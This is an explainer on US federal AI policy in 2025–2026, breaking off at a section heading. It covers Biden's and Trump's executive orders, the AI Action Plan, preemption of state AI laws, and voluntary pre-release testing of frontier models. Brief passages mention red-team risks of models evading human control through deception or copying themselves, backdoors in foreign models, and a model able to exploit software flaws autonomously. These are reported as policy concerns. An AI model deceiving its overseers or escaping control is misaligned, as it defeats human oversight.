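# Frontier AI developers and US federal AI policy under the second Trump administration

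## Who makes US federal AI policy, and with what tools

The US government promotes, tests and restricts artificial intelligence through orders, agreements, rules and laws. These most affect frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Donald Trump began his second term as president in January 2025 by repealing the oversight that his predecessor, Joe Biden, had placed on these companies. By the end of 2026, Trump's administration had set up voluntary testing of new models, restricted foreign access to one company's systems and signed an accord with the industry's leaders, while members of Congress had introduced competing bills. Nearly all the action came from the executive branch, and a president can cancel most of it alone.

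### The people and offices

The president sets AI policy mainly through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. The White House chief of staff has no AI title but influences policy by managing what reaches the president. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under its director Michael Kratsios, coordinates AI work across the government. In 2025 it shared that job with a "special advisor for AI and crypto" in the White House.

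Of the federal departments, Commerce deals with AI developers most directly. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Commerce also runs most export licensing, and export controls can cover software as well as chips. In June 2026 the administration used a temporary control to limit foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, buys AI for the military. Its electronic intelligence service, the National Security Agency (NSA), has the expertise to judge how well a model can break into computers.

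The balance among these offices shifted during the term, at least on paper. In January 2025 Trump assigned his science assistant, his special advisor for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to write an AI strategy. The June 2026 order on voluntary testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. The chief of staff, OSTP and Commerce have consulting roles, and the order does not mention the special advisor. The lobbying firm BGR noted in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the White House added the commerce secretary to those consulted only after an earlier draft.

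Congress writes the laws and approves spending, and the Senate confirms senior appointees. Congress does not always follow the president, even when his party controls it. In 2025 a Republican Congress removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's main budget bill. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recalled that vote in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), CNAS's annotated edition of the administration's strategy.

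### Five tools, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

Speeches have the least legal force of any policy tool. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Agencies and investors took note, but no company's legal duties changed. Published strategies, however official they look, have no more force than speeches until an agency acts on them.

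An executive order can have the force of law, but only if the president has the power to issue it. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for members of Congress, traces that power to two sources: Article II of the Constitution, which covers matters such as command of the armed forces, and statutes in which Congress has delegated authority. When someone challenges an order, judges often ask whether Congress authorised the action, kept silent or opposed it, a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills. A president who wants to impose a duty on AI companies therefore usually needs an existing statute that authorises it, because without one he can instruct only his own agencies.

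A president can revoke any executive order, whether their own or a predecessor's. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. An order can also fail while still in force. Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week in office, but it never closed. Outsiders can do little about such failures. Under a standard clause at the end of each, Trump's AI orders create no right that a person could enforce against the government in court.

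Agency agreements are deals between a department and a company or a state. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing office, has used them to negotiate agencies' access to commercial AI systems. Whether they belong above executive orders is debatable. An agreement has a second signatory, who may have built a budget or a product around it, and revoking the order that led to it does not by itself cancel it. But if the agreement is voluntary, either side may be free to stop cooperating without telling anyone, whereas a president normally revokes an order publicly.

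Regulations are much harder to undo. An agency issues them under authority from Congress, and they bind companies as a statute would. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones, publishes a final rule, and generally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. To repeal the rule, the agency must normally go through the same steps again. If someone sues, it must also show the court good reasons for the change, address the facts that supported the old policy, and weigh the interests of people who relied on it.

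An agency can skip public comment if it shows "good cause", and it can withdraw a final rule that has not yet been published. Congress has also exempted export controls, which are among the few federal rules that directly affect AI companies, from most of the rulemaking procedure. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework to ration access to advanced AI chips worldwide, but Trump had dropped it by July.

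A statute is the hardest policy tool to undo. Repeal takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The administration sought this durability in March 2026, when it asked Congress for a national AI standard that would displace some state laws. The Wilson Center likewise looked to Congress for "durable authority and appropriations where executive action is insufficient". But a statute can go unenforced, and Congress can stop almost any programme by refusing to fund it.

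### Three kinds of political reversal

A political reversal is a change in government policy that comes from a change in who governs or in what they want. It takes three forms:

- A new administration cancels its predecessor's policy: Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office.
- An administration changes its mind: Trump rejected a draft order on testing new models in May 2026, then signed a milder one on June 2.
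- An election shifts control of Congress: Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026.

The second kind is easy to overlook because the same people stay in charge. Trump pulled the earlier draft amid concern that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, BGR reported. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. Issuing an order at all was the larger change of mind. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called it the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier models. That slightly understates the administration's earlier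 role, since it had recommended such evaluations a year before.

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, but the effect on AI policy is not yet known. The Associated Press, in *Democrats win House, take control of Congress* (2026), called the result a "shockingly decisive rebuke" of Republican government. The new majorities will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees, as Franzen (2026) wrote in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expected a "sea change in congressional oversight". Democrats do not take control until January 2027, and Trump will still have his veto, so hearings and subpoenas are likely to come sooner than new law.

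### What Biden's order required of developers

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it gave agencies instructions on subjects from civil rights to hiring. Section 4.2, which mattered most to frontier developers, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president steer industry for national defence.

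The reporting duty applied to what the order calls "dual-use foundation models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and work across many contexts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale; and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards against their use.

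Since nobody can measure all of that before training begins, Biden added a provisional trigger based on computing power. Companies had to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data came mainly from biological sequences. A separate duty covered owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

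Companies over the line had to tell the government, on a continuing basis, about

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from sabotage and theft;
- who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run) and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

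Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the red-team reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself. Section 4.2 required only disclosure. A company did not need a licence to train a model or approval to release one, and it did not have to withhold a model because of a bad test result.

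### The repeal and the replacement

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Executive Order 14148 cancels 78 presidential actions in a single list, where the AI order takes up one line. The opening section cites diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy as reasons for the cancellations and does not mention AI.

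Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, three days after the repeal, to deal with its aftermath and set a new direction. The text of that order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Many accounts nevertheless credit the repeal to Executive Order 14179, and Trump did so himself in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

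Executive Order 14179 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that goal. Until they could do so, they were to grant every exemption the law allowed. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. The order put no duty on developers. Commerce was no longer under presidential instruction to collect their test results, because section 4.2 of Biden's order was gone, but the Defense Production Act remained law and a future president could use it in the same way.

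### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its 103 recommendations fall under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of the plan is deregulatory. The administration asked OSTP to collect complaints from businesses and the public about federal rules that hinder AI, and asked the budget office to work with agencies on revising or repealing such rules. It also called for agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding, and for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden to check whether any burdened AI innovation.

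The same document treats frontier models as a possible source of danger. It describes the inner workings of these systems as "poorly understood" and warns that the most powerful ones may soon pose new national security risks, naming cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* web page lists separate headings for evaluating those risks, for building an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and for biosecurity. Under these and related headings the administration recommended that

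- CAISI evaluate frontier systems for national security risks together with their developers, and examine foreign models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour;
- the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, lead a programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), on methods of keeping AI systems under control, and on resistance to attack;
- agencies write AI failures into their plans for responding to cyber incidents;
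- security agencies help developers protect their models against hackers and insiders;
- institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with real enforcement in place of voluntary attestation.

Two of the three dangers in Biden's definition, weapons and hacking, therefore also appear in the plan. The third, a model that evades human control, is missing from the passage on national security risks, and the closest match is the DARPA research programme. The bigger difference is that Commerce could demand red-team results under Biden's order, while CAISI works "in partnership with frontier AI developers" under the plan, so what it sees depends on what the companies agree to show it.

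Specialists in AI risk were still relieved. Caleb Withers, one of the CNAS annotators, recalled that it had been unclear whether CAISI would survive the new administration, and hoped the plan would help it attract talent and work with industry. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) especially welcomed the section on evaluations, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did.

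A year later, that caution looks right. The Wilson Center checked all 103 recommendations against the public record up to August 27, 2026. It counted seven with a completed administrative output, 54 partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 that nobody outside government could verify. Results on frontier risk were uneven. CAISI had published evaluations of several Chinese models, but the public record did not show what agencies did with the findings. The center found no new government-wide framework for DNA screening with the enforcement the plan called for. Some of that work may be secret.

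### Timeline

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers.
- January 20, 2025: Trump takes office and revokes it.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and commissions an action plan.
- July 23, 2025: The administration publishes the AI Action Plan.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws.
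- March 2026: The administration asks Congress for a national AI standard.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary testing of frontier models.
- June 2026: The administration temporarily limits foreign access to a new Anthropic system.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and AI company leaders sign a voluntary accord.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force.
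- November 3, 2026: Democrats win the House and the Senate.
- December 2026: Republicans still control Congress, with the handover due in January 2027.

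## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, so the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at the largest developers, and states have passed hundreds of AI-related laws overall, according to Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The Trump administration wants to replace these laws with a single, lighter national standard. Because Congress has not enacted one, the administration has tried to limit state regulation through lawsuits, threats to withhold grant money and new interpretations of existing statutes.

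### What preemption means

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers distinguish three kinds:

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.
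- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both the state and the federal law, or the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Congress need not have mentioned the states at all.
- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts infer Congress left the states no room, even for laws that agree with the federal ones. The Supreme Court has treated the registration of foreign nationals this way.

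A moratorium is a temporary ban on enforcing state laws. If Congress enacts one, it expressly preempts those laws until it expires, but Congress need not replace them with federal rules. A funding condition leaves the state law in force. The federal government offers a state money if it agrees not to regulate, and the state can decline. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court required Congress to state such conditions clearly and to connect them to the purpose of the grant. An agency needs authority from Congress to add its own conditions.

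The Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and agency regulations can override state law, but an executive order that only instructs agencies cannot. When Trump signed such an order against state AI laws in December 2025, many headlines announced that he had blocked states from passing them. Mike Masnick called this a failure of basic civics in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025). Law firms also advised their clients that the order did not override state laws. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* noted that Congress had deregulated the airlines by statute, whereas the president was seeking uniformity through his own powers, and that companies' legal duties had not changed.

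### The two attempts in Congress

House Republicans proposed the ten-year moratorium in Trump's 2025 budget bill. Senate supporters, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, made it a condition on broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Members of both parties had objected, as had Republican governors, who raised child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with another Republican senator collapsed.

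House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly backed them. They gave up in early December for lack of support. Trump signed his executive order about a week later, on December 11, and the Federal Register published it on December 16.

### The order of December 2025 and its results

The order commits the administration to a "minimally burdensome" national framework and assigns seven tasks. Three were due on March 11, 2026, but Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on April 24 that agencies had finished none of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has since published a draft of its part. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, was to act only after Commerce had published its list of objectionable laws.

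| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; the department has since supported two suits brought by xAI |
| Commerce publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missing in late April; no later publication confirmed |
| Commerce makes states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Conditions missing in late April; no sign by mid-June of money withheld |
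| Agencies consider similar conditions on their other grants | None | No sign by mid-June of money withheld |
| The FCC considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | No proceeding confirmed |
| The FTC explains when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Draft issued on July 1; no final version reported |
| White House advisers recommend a preemption statute to Congress | None | Four-page framework published in March |

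Much of this depends on the Commerce Department's list of state AI laws. At a minimum, the list must identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the Constitution. California was the most exposed, having enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Commerce did not answer Axios' questions about the list's delay. In October, Addicting Info still described the list only as something the president had told Commerce to produce, which is weak evidence that Commerce had not published it.

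The broadband threat covers only "non-deployment funds", the remaining federal broadband programme money that would not pay for building networks, and applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Under the Federal Register text, agencies are to consider whether they could make other grants conditional on a state either passing no conflicting AI law or signing a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasts. Under such an agreement, a state could in theory keep its law on the books without enforcing it.

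The order does not seem to have deterred states. In the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans wrote some of them. The Illinois bill on frontier developers passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the order, calling Illinois "pretty independent."

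Private pressure may have achieved more, at least in Republican states. Axios reported that the White House was calling legislators there to get bills changed, and described the approach as "whack-a-mole". If a legislature weakens or drops a bill after such a call, the task force has no need to sue, so counting lawsuits will understate the administration's influence.

### The lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

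The attorney general created the litigation task force by memo on January 9, 2026. It draws on the department's Civil Division and the solicitor general's office, among others, and takes advice from the White House on which state laws to challenge, CBS News reported. (It has a different job from the AI task force that the department set up in November 2026. That group coordinates enforcement against the misuse of AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.)

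On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join a suit that xAI had filed against Colorado on April 9. Commerce had not yet published its list of state laws, and Baker Botts had expected it to refer a law to the task force before the department acted. This was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department's announcement quotes the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but does not mention the task force.

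Colorado's law, passed in 2024, covered AI products used for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It required developers and the businesses using their products to guard against discrimination, intentional or not, and to make various reports and disclosures. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because companies would have to manage outcomes by race and sex, and because it exempted discrimination meant to promote diversity. This argument is separate from preemption, and if it is right, Congress could not pass such a law either.

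No court has ruled on xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement within days, but on a joint motion that Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, had signed. The parties told the court that legislators might soon replace or amend the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Legislators replaced it in May. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps decide something important about them, and to explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. xAI had 28 days from the change to renew its challenge, HR Dive (2026) reported. Litigation over what remained was continuing in October.

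The administration wanted the law replaced, but its role in bringing that about is less clear. Industry criticism had already led Colorado to delay the 2024 law before the Justice Department became involved.

The Minnesota case went less well for xAI, at least at first. In May 2026 the state banned AI "nudification" tools, which make fake sexualised images of real people. xAI sued on July 29, three days before the ban took effect. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it comment on a case without joining it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department argued Minnesota's definition of intimate images was broader than the federal one and could cover a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*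 noted that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

A state law can go further than a federal one and still be valid, because many federal statutes set minimum requirements that states may add to unless Congress has barred them from doing so. The filing is also hard to reconcile with a White House assurance, reported by the Associated Press, that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

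On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He left the free speech question open and found that xAI had not shown the immediate, irreparable harm an injunction requires, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The company had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. Frank wrote that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). But a federal appeals court sided with xAI at one stage and paused the ban, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Neither the Colorado order nor Frank's ruling held that federal law preempted the state's law.

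### The FTC's argument about deception

The FTC has come closest to a true preemption theory. Its draft statement of July 1, 2026, which the commission approved for comment by 2 votes to 0, reasons in three steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate and objective answers.
2. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, deceives those customers and breaks the FTC Act.
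3. A state law that pushes companies into such steering therefore demands what federal law forbids, and is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", in the words of the FTC (2026).

The FTC's example is Colorado's AI law, which it believes pressures companies to change a model's answers to avoid liability for discrimination. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its original law by the time the draft appeared, though lawyers at Covington took the FTC to mean the replacement.

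The draft's own remedy, disclosure, poses a larger difficulty. Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (Inside Privacy, 2026) says companies can reduce their risk by disclosing clearly what their systems are designed to do. If so, a company could adjust its model to satisfy Colorado, tell its customers, and obey both governments, which would remove most of the conflict. The National Consumer Law Center also attacked the second step, arguing in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that systems reproduce inaccurate and harmful material unless developers actively correct for bias. A correction may therefore make an answer more accurate. Even a final policy statement only announces how an agency reads its statute, and judges need not agree with that reading.

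### How a law on safety policies would fare

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required, roughly, that every frontier developer publish a safety framework, its own policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has begun registering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

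An act of Congress could expressly preempt this law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that a draft House bill of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That phrase would probably cover a duty to publish safety policies. The state might cite *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. But the Court distinguished a federal airline statute that gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules, and Congress could give AI developers a similar right. Because it has not done so, the state law survives express preemption.

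The argument for conflict preemption looks weak under current law. A developer can publish its policy and still obey every federal rule, and federal testing of its models is voluntary. The FTC's theory does not help either, because the state requires a document and does not regulate the model's answers. To find field preemption, a court would look for comprehensive federal regulation of frontier models, which this administration has mostly tried to avoid.

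The FCC's part of the order targets laws like this one. The president told the commission to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" that would preempt conflicting state laws, and a valid FCC rule could do that without a new statute. But Congress gave the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, and it is far from clear that this power covers what an AI company publishes about its safety tests. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out the commission's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the commission lacked the statutory authority to impose one. Opponents could challenge an AI disclosure rule on the same grounds.

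The administration could also argue that the law burdens interstate commerce. Courts sometimes strike down state laws on this ground when Congress has not acted, mainly when those laws favour in-state businesses. A publication rule that treats all large developers alike gives in-state businesses no such advantage. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A requirement to post a safety policy online should stand under that precedent.

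The main legal risk to these state laws is the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court covering California found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. xAI has challenged a separate California law on training data on compelled-disclosure and trade-secret grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A state defending a safety-policy law would answer that it is asking for facts about a product, which courts usually let governments require. That defense is stronger if the law lets each company describe what it actually does than if it makes companies take positions on disputed dangers. As with equal protection, a win for the company on this point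 would also limit what Congress could require in a national standard.

A state might lose some federal broadband funds for keeping its AI law, but the funding condition would not invalidate the law. The governor could accept the loss, agree not to enforce the law, or sue on the ground that Congress never attached this condition to the grant. The governor would face this choice only after the Commerce Department names the law and issues its funding conditions.

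### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue first that a patchwork of state laws is burdensome. The Federal Register text warns of "50 different regulatory regimes" that are hardest on start-ups. This concern has some merit. Illinois combined elements of the California and New York laws with a requirement for independent audits, so a developer that complies with California's law may not comply with Illinois's. The burden is probably more serious for laws on chatbots and automated decisions, where states have taken several different approaches and small companies may also have to comply.

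This argument is much weaker against the frontier laws. Start-ups fall below the laws' $500 million revenue threshold, and New York's law shares many of California's requirements, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* (2026). Governors also vetoed or otherwise derailed several of the broadest early state bills as too hard on the industry, the Associated Press found. The federal campaign itself also burdens businesses. In March 2026, with the Commerce list pending, S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) described businesses that had to plan around state rules without knowing which would last.

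Another premise is that AI is an interstate business and that states are regulating beyond their borders. Developers do train a model once and sell it everywhere, so a large state's rule can become the national rule. But this mainly shows that Congress may regulate AI under its power over interstate commerce. It does not show that states must refrain from regulating until Congress acts, and the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* supports the opposite conclusion.

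Another argument for preemption is competition with China. A letter to Commerce on the website of the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, warned that America risks ceding "global AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party" and cited the order's complaint about conflicting state rules. The strength of this argument depends on the state law. Requiring a company to rebuild its models for each state could plausibly slow it down, but publishing a policy it has already written takes little effort compared with training a frontier model. The Justice Department also invoked national and economic security in the Minnesota case, which concerned software for making fake sexual images, though it is difficult to see how banning such software would cause the United States to lose ground to China.

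Many state officials want federal rules too. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). It is harder to agree on whether a national standard should be a floor that states can build on or a ceiling they cannot exceed. A ceiling gives companies the uniformity they want, but if Congress sets it low or agencies fail to enforce it, states cannot fill the gap.

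The November elections strengthened the states' side of that dispute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. It suggests that the states might now move faster than Congress. Attorneys general enforce many of these laws and defend them in court. If the Justice Department brings more challenges in 2027, it will likely face more state lawyers who want to fight them.

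## Voluntary government testing of models before release

While the Trump administration was fighting state AI laws, it was building a federal programme to test frontier models before their release, with the companies' consent. The programme grew out of a small testing office that the administration inherited from Biden and renamed. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency has had the leading role, and most of the rules are secret.

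### Testing, reporting and permission

A government can oversee the release of an AI model in several ways, which differ mainly in what a company may do without the government's agreement.

- Voluntary testing: the company chooses whether to hand over a model, and may release it whatever the testers find.
- Mandatory reporting: the company must give the government information, such as its own test results, but still decides alone whether to release the model. Biden's order worked this way.
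- Preclearance: the company must submit each product and wait for approval, as a drug maker does with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
- Licensing: the company needs a permit to carry out an activity at all, as the operator of a nuclear power plant does.

Testing under the current programme is legally voluntary. In practice, the distinction between voluntary and mandatory is less clear, because the government can use other powers against a company whose release it dislikes.

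### CAISI's agreements and its directors

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the office kept much of its work. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" among the center's tasks. CAISI was also to assess rival countries' AI systems and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

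In August 2024, before Trump's return to office, the institute announced partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI later renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what the model can do and not just how often it refuses. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified facilities.

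By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That is a substantial number for a small office, but it is hard to know what the evaluations achieved. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. NIST also did not report how often a developer changed a model because of one.

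CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns lasted less than a week in April. The Ukrainian article *Trump's New AI 'Tsar' Has Already Resigned* (Syzov, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In October, Fall joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as a vice president (CSIS, 2026).

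In June the White House also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its tests of frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, connected the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, noted in a letter, Budd (2026), *CAISI Letter*, that the reports came soon after Trump had ordered a classified testing process elsewhere in the government. The executive branch can redefine CAISI's job at will because CAISI has no statute of its own, though bills in Congress would give it one.

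### Claude Mythos Preview and the change of mind

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch weaknesses in their software. When Anthropic proposed adding 70 more, the White House objected, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government. It is unclear what legal authority they had to limit the model's distribution.

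Within weeks the White House was considering a broader policy. Its Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups about the risks of models like Mythos. It also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing, and judged that the White House favoured the spy agencies.

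CAISI was already testing frontier models, as the AI Action Plan had recommended, so the May agreements were less of a "sharp change" than Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) suggested. Mythos may have helped prompt them, since the timing fits and officials increasingly cited the model as evidence of the danger, according to MeriTalk. But Mythos better explains why the White House took over a job it had left to a Commerce office, and why its order focuses on hacking and leaves out biological and chemical weapons.

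### What changed between May 21 and June 2

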